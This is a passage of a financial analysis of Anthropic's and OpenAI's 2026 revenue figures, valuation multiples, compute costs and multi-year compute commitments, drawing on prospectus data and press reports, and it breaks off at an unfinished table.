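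It is unclear how OpenAI arrived at $8 billion. It may have applied its own terms with Microsoft to Anthropic. In 2024 Anthropic made 32% of its sales through Amazon and Google. If that were still true in April, and if Anthropic kept only 20% of those sales, the overstatement would be $7.7 billion. The match may be a coincidence. But any such calculation would measure what Anthropic would earn under OpenAI's contract rather than under its own.

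### A growing dependence on partners

The gross figure is still a poor guide to how good a deal Anthropic gets from its partners. If Amazon raised its commission from 16 to 30 cents, Anthropic's reported revenue wouldn't change, and the increase would appear only as a higher cost.

Cloud partners account for a growing share of Anthropic's sales, up from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Total revenue also rose more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, so annual sales through these partners grew from under $5 million to more than $2 billion.

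Cloud providers also collect payment from customers who buy Anthropic's models through them. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and 60% of it was due to arrive through Amazon and Google, up from 42% a year earlier. The draft prospectus warns that a dispute or delay in these payments could hurt Anthropic's cash flow, even where it has its own contract with the customer. Cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much computing capacity they give it and how hard they promote its models. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers, but they also have competing models.

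Anthropic presents the arrangement as an advantage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell to a vast number of businesses, and Anthropic argues that no single company could easily reach as many directly. The 16 cents may well be a low price for that access. A software company that sells directly has to pay its own salespeople, and their salaries are not subtracted from its reported revenue.

### Grossing up OpenAI instead

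Dresser proposed putting Anthropic's revenue on a net basis. Putting OpenAI's revenue on a gross basis, by adding everything customers paid Microsoft for OpenAI's models, is a much bigger threat to Anthropic's April lead.

Asplund (2026), in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, tried this for the research firm Sacra and estimated that 10% of OpenAI's revenue, or $2.5 billion of a $25 billion run rate, was its share of Microsoft's sales. If OpenAI receives 20 cents of each dollar, customers were paying Microsoft $12.5 billion. Adding the $10 billion that Microsoft kept brings OpenAI to about $35 billion, well ahead of Anthropic's $30 billion.

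Each dollar of OpenAI's share stands for $5 of customer spending, so any error in the 10% estimate grows fivefold. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as reported in the press, suggest a much lower figure. Cape Fear Advisors note that only $303 million of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in revenue, or 2.3%, came from Microsoft. Using 2.3% instead raises the $25 billion to only $27.3 billion, which leaves Anthropic ahead. But the $303 million could be incomplete if, for example, the two companies offset some of what they owe each other.

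OpenAI's own conversion supports the higher estimate. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) says that the $70 billion run rate news outlets reported in September was OpenAI's $50 billion restated by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted a direct comparison. That restatement added 40%. The same increase would turn $25 billion into $35 billion, which matches Asplund's estimate.

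This is not strong confirmation, because OpenAI had an interest in a high number. Between February and September, OpenAI also gained permission to sell its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so partners may have handled a larger share of its sales by September. The adjustment for April could have been from about $2 billion to $10 billion, and which company had more revenue depends on whether it was above or below $5 billion.

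Some professional investors also tried to convert the two companies' run rates to a common basis and concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately, Bloomberg reported on October 10. 董 (Dong Jing) relayed the story for Wallstreetcn in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. Technology stocks had fallen that Thursday, partly because these attempted conversions had raised worries about OpenAI's growth. Aswath Damodaran, a New York University finance professor known for his work on valuation, told Bloomberg that either method is acceptable in principle if a company applies it consistently.

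Gross revenue is closer to how much customers spend on a company's models, and on that basis it is uncertain which company was ahead in April. Net revenue is closer to what a company has available to pay its own costs, which matters more to someone buying its shares. Anthropic was probably ahead on net revenue by about $3 billion, or about 10%. That margin is modest, given that each company calculated its own run rate, and OpenAI had been ahead on any basis a few weeks earlier.

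### The quarterly results

OpenAI still had more revenue in the first quarter because reported revenue lags behind a run rate. Its $5.7 billion was nearly $1 billion more than Anthropic's, according to Digital Today, citing The Information. After that, the gap became too wide for accounting differences to change which company was ahead. OpenAI's third-quarter figure below comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the adjusted columns apply the percentages calculated above.

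| 2026, in billions | OpenAI as reported | OpenAI plus 40% | Anthropic as reported | Anthropic less 7.7% | Anthropic less 26.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $5.7 | $8.0 | $4.7 | $4.4 | $3.5 |
| April–June | $6.7 | $9.4 | $11.6 | $10.7 | $8.5 |
| July–September | $10.0 | $14.0 | $17.0 | $15.7 | $12.4 |

The 7.7% is the partners' estimated cut, the 26.7% is Dresser's claim, and the 40% is OpenAI's restatement for investors. In the second and third quarters, Anthropic leads on a net basis even with Dresser's claim accepted in full, and on a gross basis with OpenAI's restatement. OpenAI leads only if Dresser's 26.7% is deducted from Anthropic's revenue and 40% is added to OpenAI's, which reverses the original inconsistency by comparing Anthropic's net revenue with OpenAI's gross revenue.

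The quarterly results can't show which company was ahead on April 6. But when Digital Today reported OpenAI's first-quarter revenue, Anthropic's run rate was about $45 billion and OpenAI's had recently passed $30 billion. Adding 40% to OpenAI's figure to put it on a gross basis gives $42 billion. So even if OpenAI was still ahead on that basis at the time of the $800 billion offers, Anthropic had very likely passed it within about two months.

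Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in the second quarter. The ratio then stopped rising and was about the same in the third quarter, when both companies' revenue grew by nearly half.

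## The revenue multiple, compared with OpenAI's $852 billion valuation

At $800 billion, Anthropic's revenue multiple was 26.7 (800 ÷ 30). OpenAI's was 34.1 (852 ÷ 25). OpenAI was 28% more expensive per dollar of annualized revenue, although its revenue was growing much more slowly. But both multiples depend a good deal on the revenue measure used, and OpenAI's also depends on whether the valuation includes the money it had just raised.

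| Revenue measure | Anthropic's revenue | Multiple at $800 billion | OpenAI's revenue | Multiple at $852 billion (post-money) | Multiple at $730 billion (pre-money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $30 billion | 26.7 | $25 billion | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Run rate less cloud partners' estimated cut | $27.7 billion | 28.9 | $25 billion | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Run rate less the disputed $8 billion | $22 billion | 36.4 | $25 billion | 34.1 | 29.2 |
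| First quarter times four | $18.9 billion | 42.3 | $22.8 billion | 37.4 | 32.0 |
| Past twelve months | $8.9 billion | 89 | $15.5–17.8 billion | 48–55 | 41–47 |

OpenAI's revenue is the same in the first three rows because it already excludes Microsoft's share of sales. Its revenue for the past twelve months is an estimate, calculated by adding the $13.1 billion from 2025 to the $5.7 billion from the first quarter of 2026 and subtracting revenue from the first quarter of 2025. That quarter's revenue was probably between $1 billion and $3.3 billion. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was making $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024, and a growing company's first quarter should be below its quarterly average for the year, which was $3.3 billion in 2025.

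Relative to revenue, Anthropic was cheaper than OpenAI only on the run rate. It was more expensive on first-quarter revenue and much more expensive on revenue from the past twelve months. Investors pay for future revenue, so the latest figure is the most relevant, but someone who suspected that March was a fluke would have preferred the quarterly figure.

For OpenAI, the pre-money valuation is better to divide by revenue. Suppose a company with $1 billion of revenue is worth $20 billion and then raises $10 billion. Its post-money multiple rises from 20 to 30, although the business hasn't changed and the extra $10 billion is cash. OpenAI's new money made up a seventh of its $852 billion valuation.

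If the $800 billion was also a pre-money figure, the gap narrows, with Anthropic at 26.7 times revenue and OpenAI at 29.2. Subtracting the cloud partners' estimated cut from Anthropic's revenue raises its multiple to 28.9, or to 27.8 if the $800 billion included $30 billion of new money. OpenAI's 28% premium then shrinks to between 1% and 5%. Counting OpenAI's cloud sales gross instead would put its revenue somewhere between $27 billion and $35 billion and its multiple between 21 and 27, no higher than Anthropic's.

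Investors were paying about the same per dollar of revenue at both companies. That is odd, because Anthropic's run rate had been growing by about 50% a month and OpenAI's by about 8%.

### Why Anthropic's price doubled

A valuation is revenue times the revenue multiple, so a change in valuation comes from a change in revenue, the multiple, or both. In February, Anthropic's post-money valuation of $380 billion was 27.1 times its run rate of $14 billion. By April, the multiple fell slightly to 26.7. The valuation grew by a factor of 2.11 and the run rate by a factor of 2.14, so revenue growth accounts for the whole increase in valuation. Measured from February's pre-money valuation of $350 billion, the multiple rose from 25.0 to 26.7, but revenue growth still accounts for nearly all of the increase in valuation.

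The same calculation works for the earlier rounds, using recognized revenue from the last quarter completed before each one:

| Date | Valuation | Last quarter's revenue times four | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.8 billion | 78 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $3.1 billion | 58 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $8.2 billion | 47 |
| April 2026 (offers) | $800 billion | $18.9 billion | 42 |

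Over thirteen months the valuation rose 13-fold and quarterly revenue 24-fold, so the multiple fell by nearly half. This rules out the simplest kind of mania, in which investors bid up a business that isn't growing. But $800 billion could still have been too high a price, since a multiple that was too high in February would still have been too high in April.

Applying the same multiple to a company that has just doubled in size also implies a higher forecast of its eventual size. Suppose investors expect Anthropic to be worth 10 times its revenue once its growth has slowed. If we ignore the return they want for waiting, a price of $380 billion requires revenue to reach $38 billion, 2.7 times February's $14 billion. By April, revenue was most of the way to that target. If investors had kept the same target, the price would have stayed at $380 billion and the multiple would have dropped to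 12.7. At $800 billion, the target becomes $80 billion, again 2.7 times current revenue. In two months, the bidders had more than doubled the size they expected Anthropic to reach, and this would be true for any multiple used in place of 10.

The Next Web wrote that Anthropic's growth had exceeded even bullish projections. That was some reason to raise the target, because it was evidence that the market is bigger than optimists thought. But some of the new revenue may only have come early. A bank that adopts Claude in March instead of December adds to this year's revenue without making Anthropic larger in the long run. Two months of sales aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The multiple in the table fell by 9% in April, after falling by 20% or more at the two previous rounds as revenue grew, so the April bidders were treating more of the growth as a sign of further growth.

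### OpenAI's $122 billion round

OpenAI closed its round on March 31 with $122 billion of what it called "committed capital". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each. OpenAI had already announced that $110 billion in February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). The last $12 billion came from a wider group of investors, with about $3 billion of it from individuals who invested through their banks. Microsoft, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and large asset managers such as BlackRock and Fidelity also took part.

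OpenAI's valuation had nearly tripled in a year. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) puts it at $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025. OpenAI's revenue was roughly $1 billion a quarter at the time of the $300 billion valuation, which was therefore about 75 times annualized revenue. Anthropic raised money that month at a multiple of 78, so investors were already valuing the two companies at similar multiples a year before the April offers.

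Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's investment, 29% of the $122 billion round, depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that money, OpenAI would have raised $87 billion, and its post-money valuation at the same share price would be $817 billion. SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan to pay for its investment.

A condition like Amazon's can also make an investor willing to agree to a higher price. Suppose a share will be worth $14 if a company lists and $6 if it doesn't, with even odds. An investor who has to pay today should offer no more than $10. An investor who pays only if the company lists can agree to $12, because they gain $2 if it lists and owe nothing if it doesn't. The effect on OpenAI's valuation was probably modest, since most of the round had no reported condition of this kind, but it means the $852 billion isn't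 purely a cash price. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI, so they have a reason to invest beyond the return on the shares.

Existing shareholders can also have other motives. Parmar (2026), in *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers*, notes that companies often invite current investors to buy more in a new round. Founders may resent a refusal, so an investor may buy the shares and then sell some on the secondary market.

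Even so, OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is much firmer evidence than the $800 billion figure from Anthropic's mid-April offers, because investors committed tens of billions of dollars at OpenAI's price, while the offers only roughly indicate what some investors would have paid. But OpenAI's price is also older, since its largest investors committed in February, before Anthropic's revenue took off. Anthropic was also turning its offers down, which suggests it expected a better price later or had no immediate need for the money.

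Some of OpenAI's backers doubted its valuation by then. The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times report, quotes an investor in both companies who said buying into OpenAI's round meant assuming a stock market valuation of at least $1.2 trillion. That would be 48 times its $25 billion run rate. The investor found this harder to justify when Anthropic's last valuation was only $380 billion. The article appeared on April 14, the same day as the first report of the $800 billion offers, so almost nobody could still buy Anthropic shares at the lower $380 billion valuation. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, replied that the round had attracted more money than the company was seeking and closed in record time.

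### OpenAI's shares on the secondary market

The day after OpenAI closed its round, Parmar reported in Bloomberg that the company's existing shares had become hard to sell. About half a dozen funds had asked Next Round Capital, a marketplace for private shares, to sell some $600 million of OpenAI stock. Its founder, Ken Smythe, said none of the hundreds of institutions it dealt with wanted the shares, while buyers had $2 billion ready for Anthropic. Bids for OpenAI were at a valuation of about $765 billion, 10% below the price of the new round, and bids for Anthropic were at about $600 billion.

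Despite that contrast, the two multiples were close. On April 1 the latest public figure for Anthropic's run rate was $19 billion, so the $600 billion bid was 31.6 times the revenue buyers knew about. Bids for OpenAI were at 30.6 times. Five days later Anthropic announced a run rate of $30 billion, which lowered its multiple at the same bid to 20 and gave buyers a reason to offer more.

By April 23 they had done so. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was at about $1 trillion on Forge and OpenAI at about $880 billion. Those prices are 33 and 35 times their respective run rates. OpenAI's price looks surprisingly high given the weak demand for its shares three weeks earlier. Caplight counted five sellers for every buyer of OpenAI shares in the first quarter, and Anderson of Rainmaker Securities described interest as "tepid", with bids often below $852 billion. The $880 billion may reflect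 what sellers were asking more than what buyers would pay.

Demand for OpenAI's existing shares was weak partly because the company had just issued an enormous number of new ones. Parmar reports that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were also offering OpenAI stock to wealthy clients without the usual cut of profits. OpenAI said it had set up this free channel to undercut expensive brokers. Goldman still charged its normal fee on Anthropic shares, often 15% to 20% of the gain. Investors who could buy OpenAI shares cheaply from a bank had little reason to pay a broker, while Anthropic was not selling new shares that month. The secondary market therefore exaggerated how much more investors wanted Anthropic, although a 10% discount on a round that had just closed is still a bad sign for OpenAI.

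### Swapping the multiples

At OpenAI's headline multiple, Anthropic would have been worth $1.02 trillion (34.1 × $30 billion), 28% more than the offers. At OpenAI's pre-money multiple of 29.2, it would have been worth $876 billion, less than 10% more than the offers. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would have been worth $667 billion (26.7 × $25 billion), 22% less than the valuation its investors had agreed to.

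This calculation can't show which company was mispriced. In a column published before the offers became public, Peers cited Anthropic's $30 billion run rate to argue that OpenAI was overvalued. The comparison looked extreme then because Anthropic's last official valuation was only 12.7 times that run rate. But investors had agreed to that valuation when the run rate was $14 billion, so most of the apparent bargain came from dividing an old price by new revenue.

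Adam Crawley, a co-founder of the share marketplace Augment, drew the opposite conclusion and expected Anthropic's price to rise. "People are betting that Anthropic's valuation will catch up with OpenAI's," he told Parmar. Forge's $1 trillion figure in late April is close to the $1.02 trillion that the swap gives. Traders who value Anthropic by comparison with OpenAI will arrive at such a number whether or not OpenAI's own price makes sense, so the match doesn't confirm the valuation.

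### Explanations for the gap

Anthropic was growing faster, which normally justifies a higher multiple, so growth can't explain why OpenAI's was higher. Judged on revenue alone, the two headline valuations are consistent only if OpenAI retakes the lead. Its valuation was 6.5% above Anthropic's, so if the companies end up equally profitable, its revenue, which was 17% smaller in April, would have to end up 6.5% larger. On the pre-money figure, OpenAI's revenue could stay about 9% below Anthropic's. An investor could reasonably have expected OpenAI to end up with more revenue in February, when its run rate was nearly twice Anthropic's, but by April that required thinking much of Anthropic's growth was temporary.

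The difference in customers should also have favored Anthropic, which sold mainly to businesses. Businesses accounted for about 40% of OpenAI's revenue, up from 30% a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026). Investors tend to prefer business customers because they spend more and stay longer. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a June research note for the data firm PitchBook, puts OpenAI's yearly retention of business customers at 88% and the share of its subscribers who leave within a year at 41%.

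However, business customers are not very loyal to any one lab. Rolfes also estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% to 27% in about eighteen months, while Anthropic's rose from 24% to 40%. The estimates draw on data from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and the 2026 figures are interpolated. If the estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic could lose its lead as quickly as OpenAI did, so a careful buyer would not pay much extra for that lead.

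OpenAI's clearest advantage was its audience. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million paid for a subscription. The rest brought in almost nothing, but OpenAI might eventually earn money from them through advertising. Businesses brought in about $10 billion of OpenAI's $25 billion run rate, which would be worth $267 billion at Anthropic's multiple of 26.7. Subtracting that from OpenAI's $730 billion pre-money valuation leaves $463 billion as the value investors put on the consumer side, or about $510 per weekly user. Those users brought in an average of about $17 each per year.

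The consumer side therefore had a multiple of 31, which values it $63 billion higher than Anthropic's multiple would. Another $2.4 billion of annual revenue would close that gap. Rolfes reports that OpenAI projected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, so the audience could account for the gap in pre-money terms if the projection held. Closing the headline gap of $185 billion would take nearly $7 billion more in annual revenue.

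In March the advertising pilot had only just passed an annual rate of $100 million, or about 11 cents per user. Rolfes estimates that serving the free users cost about $2.9 billion, more than the projected advertising revenue. Rolfes also says that weekly users peaked at 920 million in February, short of the billion OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. The company projected $100 billion of advertising revenue by 2030, which took Google around 17 years to reach. OpenAI's audience is a reason to pay more for the company, but in April the value of that audience depended on an advertising business that was a few weeks old.

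OpenAI had also signed up for far more computing capacity than Anthropic. It told investors in April that it had secured 8 gigawatts, which it claimed Anthropic would not match until the end of 2027. Anthropic had been having outages, and a person who worked on OpenAI's infrastructure told the Financial Times that "even if our model is less good, we can just serve it". On this view, OpenAI's multiple was higher because it could meet demand that Anthropic had to turn away.

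That argument would be stronger if a lack of capacity had held OpenAI back. Anthropic had less computing capacity but grew several times faster in the first quarter, and Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, a note from late April, says OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets. The commitments also resemble debt, because OpenAI has to pay whether or not the customers come. Rolfes puts them at more than $1.15 trillion, about twelve times Anthropic's, and notes that a contract with the software company Oracle alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI's projected net revenue for that year. The capacity could be worth a great deal if the customers do come, but a cautious investor would have lowered OpenAI's multiple because of the commitments.

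Accounting explains part of the gap between the headline multiples, though less than OpenAI suggested. For Anthropic's multiple to reach 34.1, its revenue would have to be $23.5 billion, $6.5 billion less than it reported. Subtracting the partners' estimated cut of about $2.3 billion closes roughly 30% of the gap, and using OpenAI's pre-money valuation closes another two-thirds of it.

Timing probably explains much of why Anthropic's much faster growth earned it so little extra. On the companies' run rates at the end of December, Anthropic's February valuation was 42 times revenue and OpenAI's $852 billion was 40 times. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in a quarter, and investors had only weeks to decide how much of the increase would last. OpenAI's valuation may also have limited the offers. A fund investing at $800 billion could tell its backers that it was getting a lower valuation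 than others had accepted for the best-known company in the field, which would not be true at $1 trillion. This is speculation, but it would fit Crawley's description of investors who expected Anthropic to catch up.

### Other companies' multiples

Rolfes' note compares Anthropic and OpenAI with other private firms. The table below combines his figures for those firms with the April headline multiples.

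| Company | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | 24.8 |
| Anthropic (April offers) | $800 billion | $30 billion | 26.7 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34.1 |
| xAI | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | none | – |

Databricks sells software that companies use to store and analyze their data. xAI is Elon Musk's AI lab, and Safe Superintelligence is a research lab led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A multiple of 26.7 looks unremarkable next to theirs, but these companies are a poor test of whether it was too high, because their valuations also come from private deals and enthusiasm for AI probably raised all of them. The xAI figure is particularly weak evidence because it comes from the lab's merger with SpaceX, which Musk also controls, and no outside buyer had to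 pay it.

Revenue multiples also leave out profit. A company's revenue multiple equals its profit margin times its price as a multiple of profit. If Anthropic eventually kept 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, paying 26.7 times revenue would mean paying 89 times the profit on its current sales. If it kept 15 cents, the figure would be 178. In April, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had an established profit margin, so investors had to guess what it would be.

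Growth complicates the comparison further. Two companies might each have $1 billion of revenue and a valuation of $25 billion, and so the same multiple of 25. Suppose the first grows by 50% a year and keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, while the second doubles its revenue every year and keeps 15 cents. After about two and a half years, the second has twice the revenue and the same profit. It was the better buy if it continues to grow faster, and the worse one if its growth stops sooner.

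Rolfes describes Databricks as already cash flow positive. Anthropic was losing money in the first quarter, but it added $11 billion to its run rate in about five weeks, twice Databricks' total run rate. A buyer paying about 25 times revenue for Databricks could rely on the cash it already produced, while a buyer paying 27 times revenue for Anthropic had to rely on very recent growth and on profits it had yet to make.

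## Compute costs and investors who are also suppliers

The share of revenue Anthropic can keep as profit depends mostly on what it pays for compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power that train and run its models. An ordinary software company writes a program once and can sell it to another customer at little extra cost. If it spends $20 on hosting and support for every $100 of sales, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) is 80%. A language model has to do a new calculation for every answer, so its running costs rise with use. Having Claude rewrite a large program takes far more computing time than asking it for a recipe.

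Anthropic also has to keep training new models. Customers move quickly to newer models, so a lab that stopped training to save money would probably lose most of its sales to competitors. An accounting software company could skip a year of development and keep nearly all its customers. A dollar of AI revenue is therefore worth less than a dollar of ordinary software revenue, unless the AI revenue grows faster.

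### Where a dollar of revenue goes

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $17.0 billion to earn $16.3 billion, or $1.04 for each dollar of revenue. It went roughly like this:

| Cost, January–June 2026 | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | 15 cents |
| Training, research and other compute | $6.5 billion | 40 cents |
| Cloud partners' commission | $1.3 billion | 8 cents |
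| Stock pay, donations and legal settlements | $2.3 billion | 14 cents |
| Salaries and everything else | $4.5 billion | 27 cents |

The first row comes from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The second row is the rest of the $8.945 billion total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), assuming serving costs are almost all compute. The commission row uses the 2025 rate of 16 cents per dollar of partner sales.

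The fourth row relies on Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which leaves those items out. This was $4.1 billion for the first nine months, against an actual operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), an article by 吕 (Lü Qian) on the Chinese business news site Yicai. The difference is $5.4 billion, of which about $3 billion fell in the third quarter. The last row is the remainder.

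A serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue would mean a gross margin of 85%, as good as at most software companies. Anthropic's costs would then be unusual because of training and research, and each answer would be fairly cheap. But Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose by 135% in a year in which revenue rose fourteenfold. Either the models became much cheaper to run relative to their price, or some of the compute used to answer customers is recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Companies have some discretion over how they record compute, since the same chips can train a model at night and serve customers during the day. Kahn also describes $9.7 billion as spending on research compute, but that is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense, so it must include researchers' pay and other costs.

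### From 71 cents to 48 and back to 58

Before the prospectus came out, investors had figures only for total compute costs. In a June PitchBook note on Anthropic, Rolfes wrote that the company had spent 71 cents per dollar of revenue on compute in the first quarter and projected 56 cents for the second. He subtracted each figure from a dollar to get gross margins of 29% and 44%.

The prospectus can be used to check compute costs. Sacra reports that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense, which implies an expense of about $5.6 billion. Subtracting that from the half-year total gives the first-quarter expense.

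| 2026 | Compute expense | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | –$1.67 billion |
| April–June | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$0.97 billion |
| July–September | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | –$0.57 billion |

Rolfes' 71 cents almost exactly matches Anthropic's total compute expense, so it includes training. Gross margins normally exclude training, so 29% and 44% are too low as gross margins. They also omit direct costs other than compute, such as customer support. Including those costs would lower them, though probably by much less than excluding training would raise them. The 44% also relied on a projection that turned out too pessimistic. Rolfes' method applied to the actual figures gives 52% for the second quarter and 42% for the third. These percentages still measure what Anthropic has left to pay its staff and partners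 after all its compute bills.

Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The prospectus attributes the improvement since then to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already committed to. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute expense by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

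In the third quarter, each extra dollar of revenue came with 80 cents of extra compute expense, ten cents more than before. Rolfes had named this quarter as the real test because Anthropic's discount at Colossus, a group of data centers owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, was due to end in July. He had written that the pessimists' case on profitability would collapse if the cost ratio held at full price.

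### Two quarters of operating results

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rolfes had expected about $559 million before stock pay and thought stock pay might turn that into a loss. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo quotes the amended prospectus, which attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

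Short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, but the prospectus doesn't quantify the difference in that passage. If short-term compute costs 50% more, the same capacity under a long contract would have cost $3.3 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. Compute would have cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the same as in the second quarter. A premium of that size would explain the whole deterioration, and Anthropic could expect to recover as cheaper capacity arrives. If the premium was only 10%, most of the increase has some other cause. Price cuts also contributed, because they lowered revenue without reducing compute costs.

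Anthropic prefers an adjusted operating margin, which fell from 19% to 15%. The unadjusted margin in the third quarter was –3%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) attributes the gap to $1.07 billion of stock pay and $1.96 billion of charitable contributions. Excluding the donations is reasonable when judging the business, at least if they don't recur every quarter. Excluding stock pay is harder to justify, because employees would want more cash without it and each new share dilutes existing shareholders. Removing only the donations gives a third-quarter margin of about 8%, almost the same as the second quarter's unadjusted margin.

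The net loss looks much worse, at $23.3 billion for the third quarter and $104.0 billion for the first nine months. Revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of the nine-month figure. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, the note does too, and under accounting rules the company must record the increase as a cost, although it pays nobody. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put "loss" in quotation marks for this reason. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same nine months, according to Sacra, after using $2 billion a year earlier.

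OpenAI's most recent full-year accounts show much heavier losses. Cape Fear Advisors cite an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion for 2025, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost 4 cents per dollar in the first nine months of 2026. The comparison favors Anthropic because the periods differ. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute alone for each dollar of revenue, so it was also losing heavily that year. It was briefly profitable when its revenue grew faster than its compute contracts.

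### Adding up the commitments

Those contracts have since grown much larger. Anthropic's October filing left the total blank, so reporters added it up themselves. In Fortune, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) described a "$441 billion asterisk". Within a day of that article, the magazine also published *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and Kahn's estimate of as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic then published its own total of $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10.

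Most of the disagreement comes from which contracts each total includes:

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $389.9 billion | The same three, at October's slightly lower Google figure, plus up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI division |
| $475 billion | All large cloud contracts, including smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda |
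| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus leases of chips |
| $895.4–900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have yet to begin |

The first figure comes from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the next three come from Kahn. Leases are the largest addition. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, but spent only $482 million on property and equipment in six months. Adding those leases to the $475 billion of cloud contracts gives $796 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure.

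Even the largest total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Zinner describes what is probably the same arrangement, which covers Google's TPU chips and which Anthropic left out because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms.

But the total also overstates what Anthropic must pay. Lü writes that about $213.8 billion of it comes with termination rights or depends on conditions, such as a partner finding financing or a regulator giving approval. Either side can also cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Spending will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, so Anthropic could leave by the middle of 2027 having paid less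 than $30 billion of the $120.5 billion. SpaceX, which sells a competing model, could also leave. Rolfes estimated in June that an emergency move to other data centers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

The timing of the commitments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that, in the November 10 version, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. To spend $70.7 billion on compute in a year and keep that spending at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $122 billion in revenue, 1.8 times its third-quarter pace. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average $117 billion a year, which would require about $200 billion in annual revenue at the same ratio.

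Anthropic's obligations were much smaller in April. Rolfes estimated that month that OpenAI had committed to about twelve times as much as Anthropic, which implies roughly $96 billion for Anthropic. He probably missed contracts that weren't public yet, but most of the $900 billion in commitments appears to have come later. Seven months after the April offers, Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers exceeded the $800 billion valuation investors had offered.

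### Paying for unused capacity

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it owes the difference, with some exceptions. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

Suppose a company expects $100 million of revenue next year. It needs 50 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, so it signs a $50 million compute contract that it must pay even if revenue falls short. Its other costs are $40 million. If demand exceeds the forecast, it can rent more capacity at short notice at a 50% higher price.

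| | Weak demand | As planned | Strong demand |
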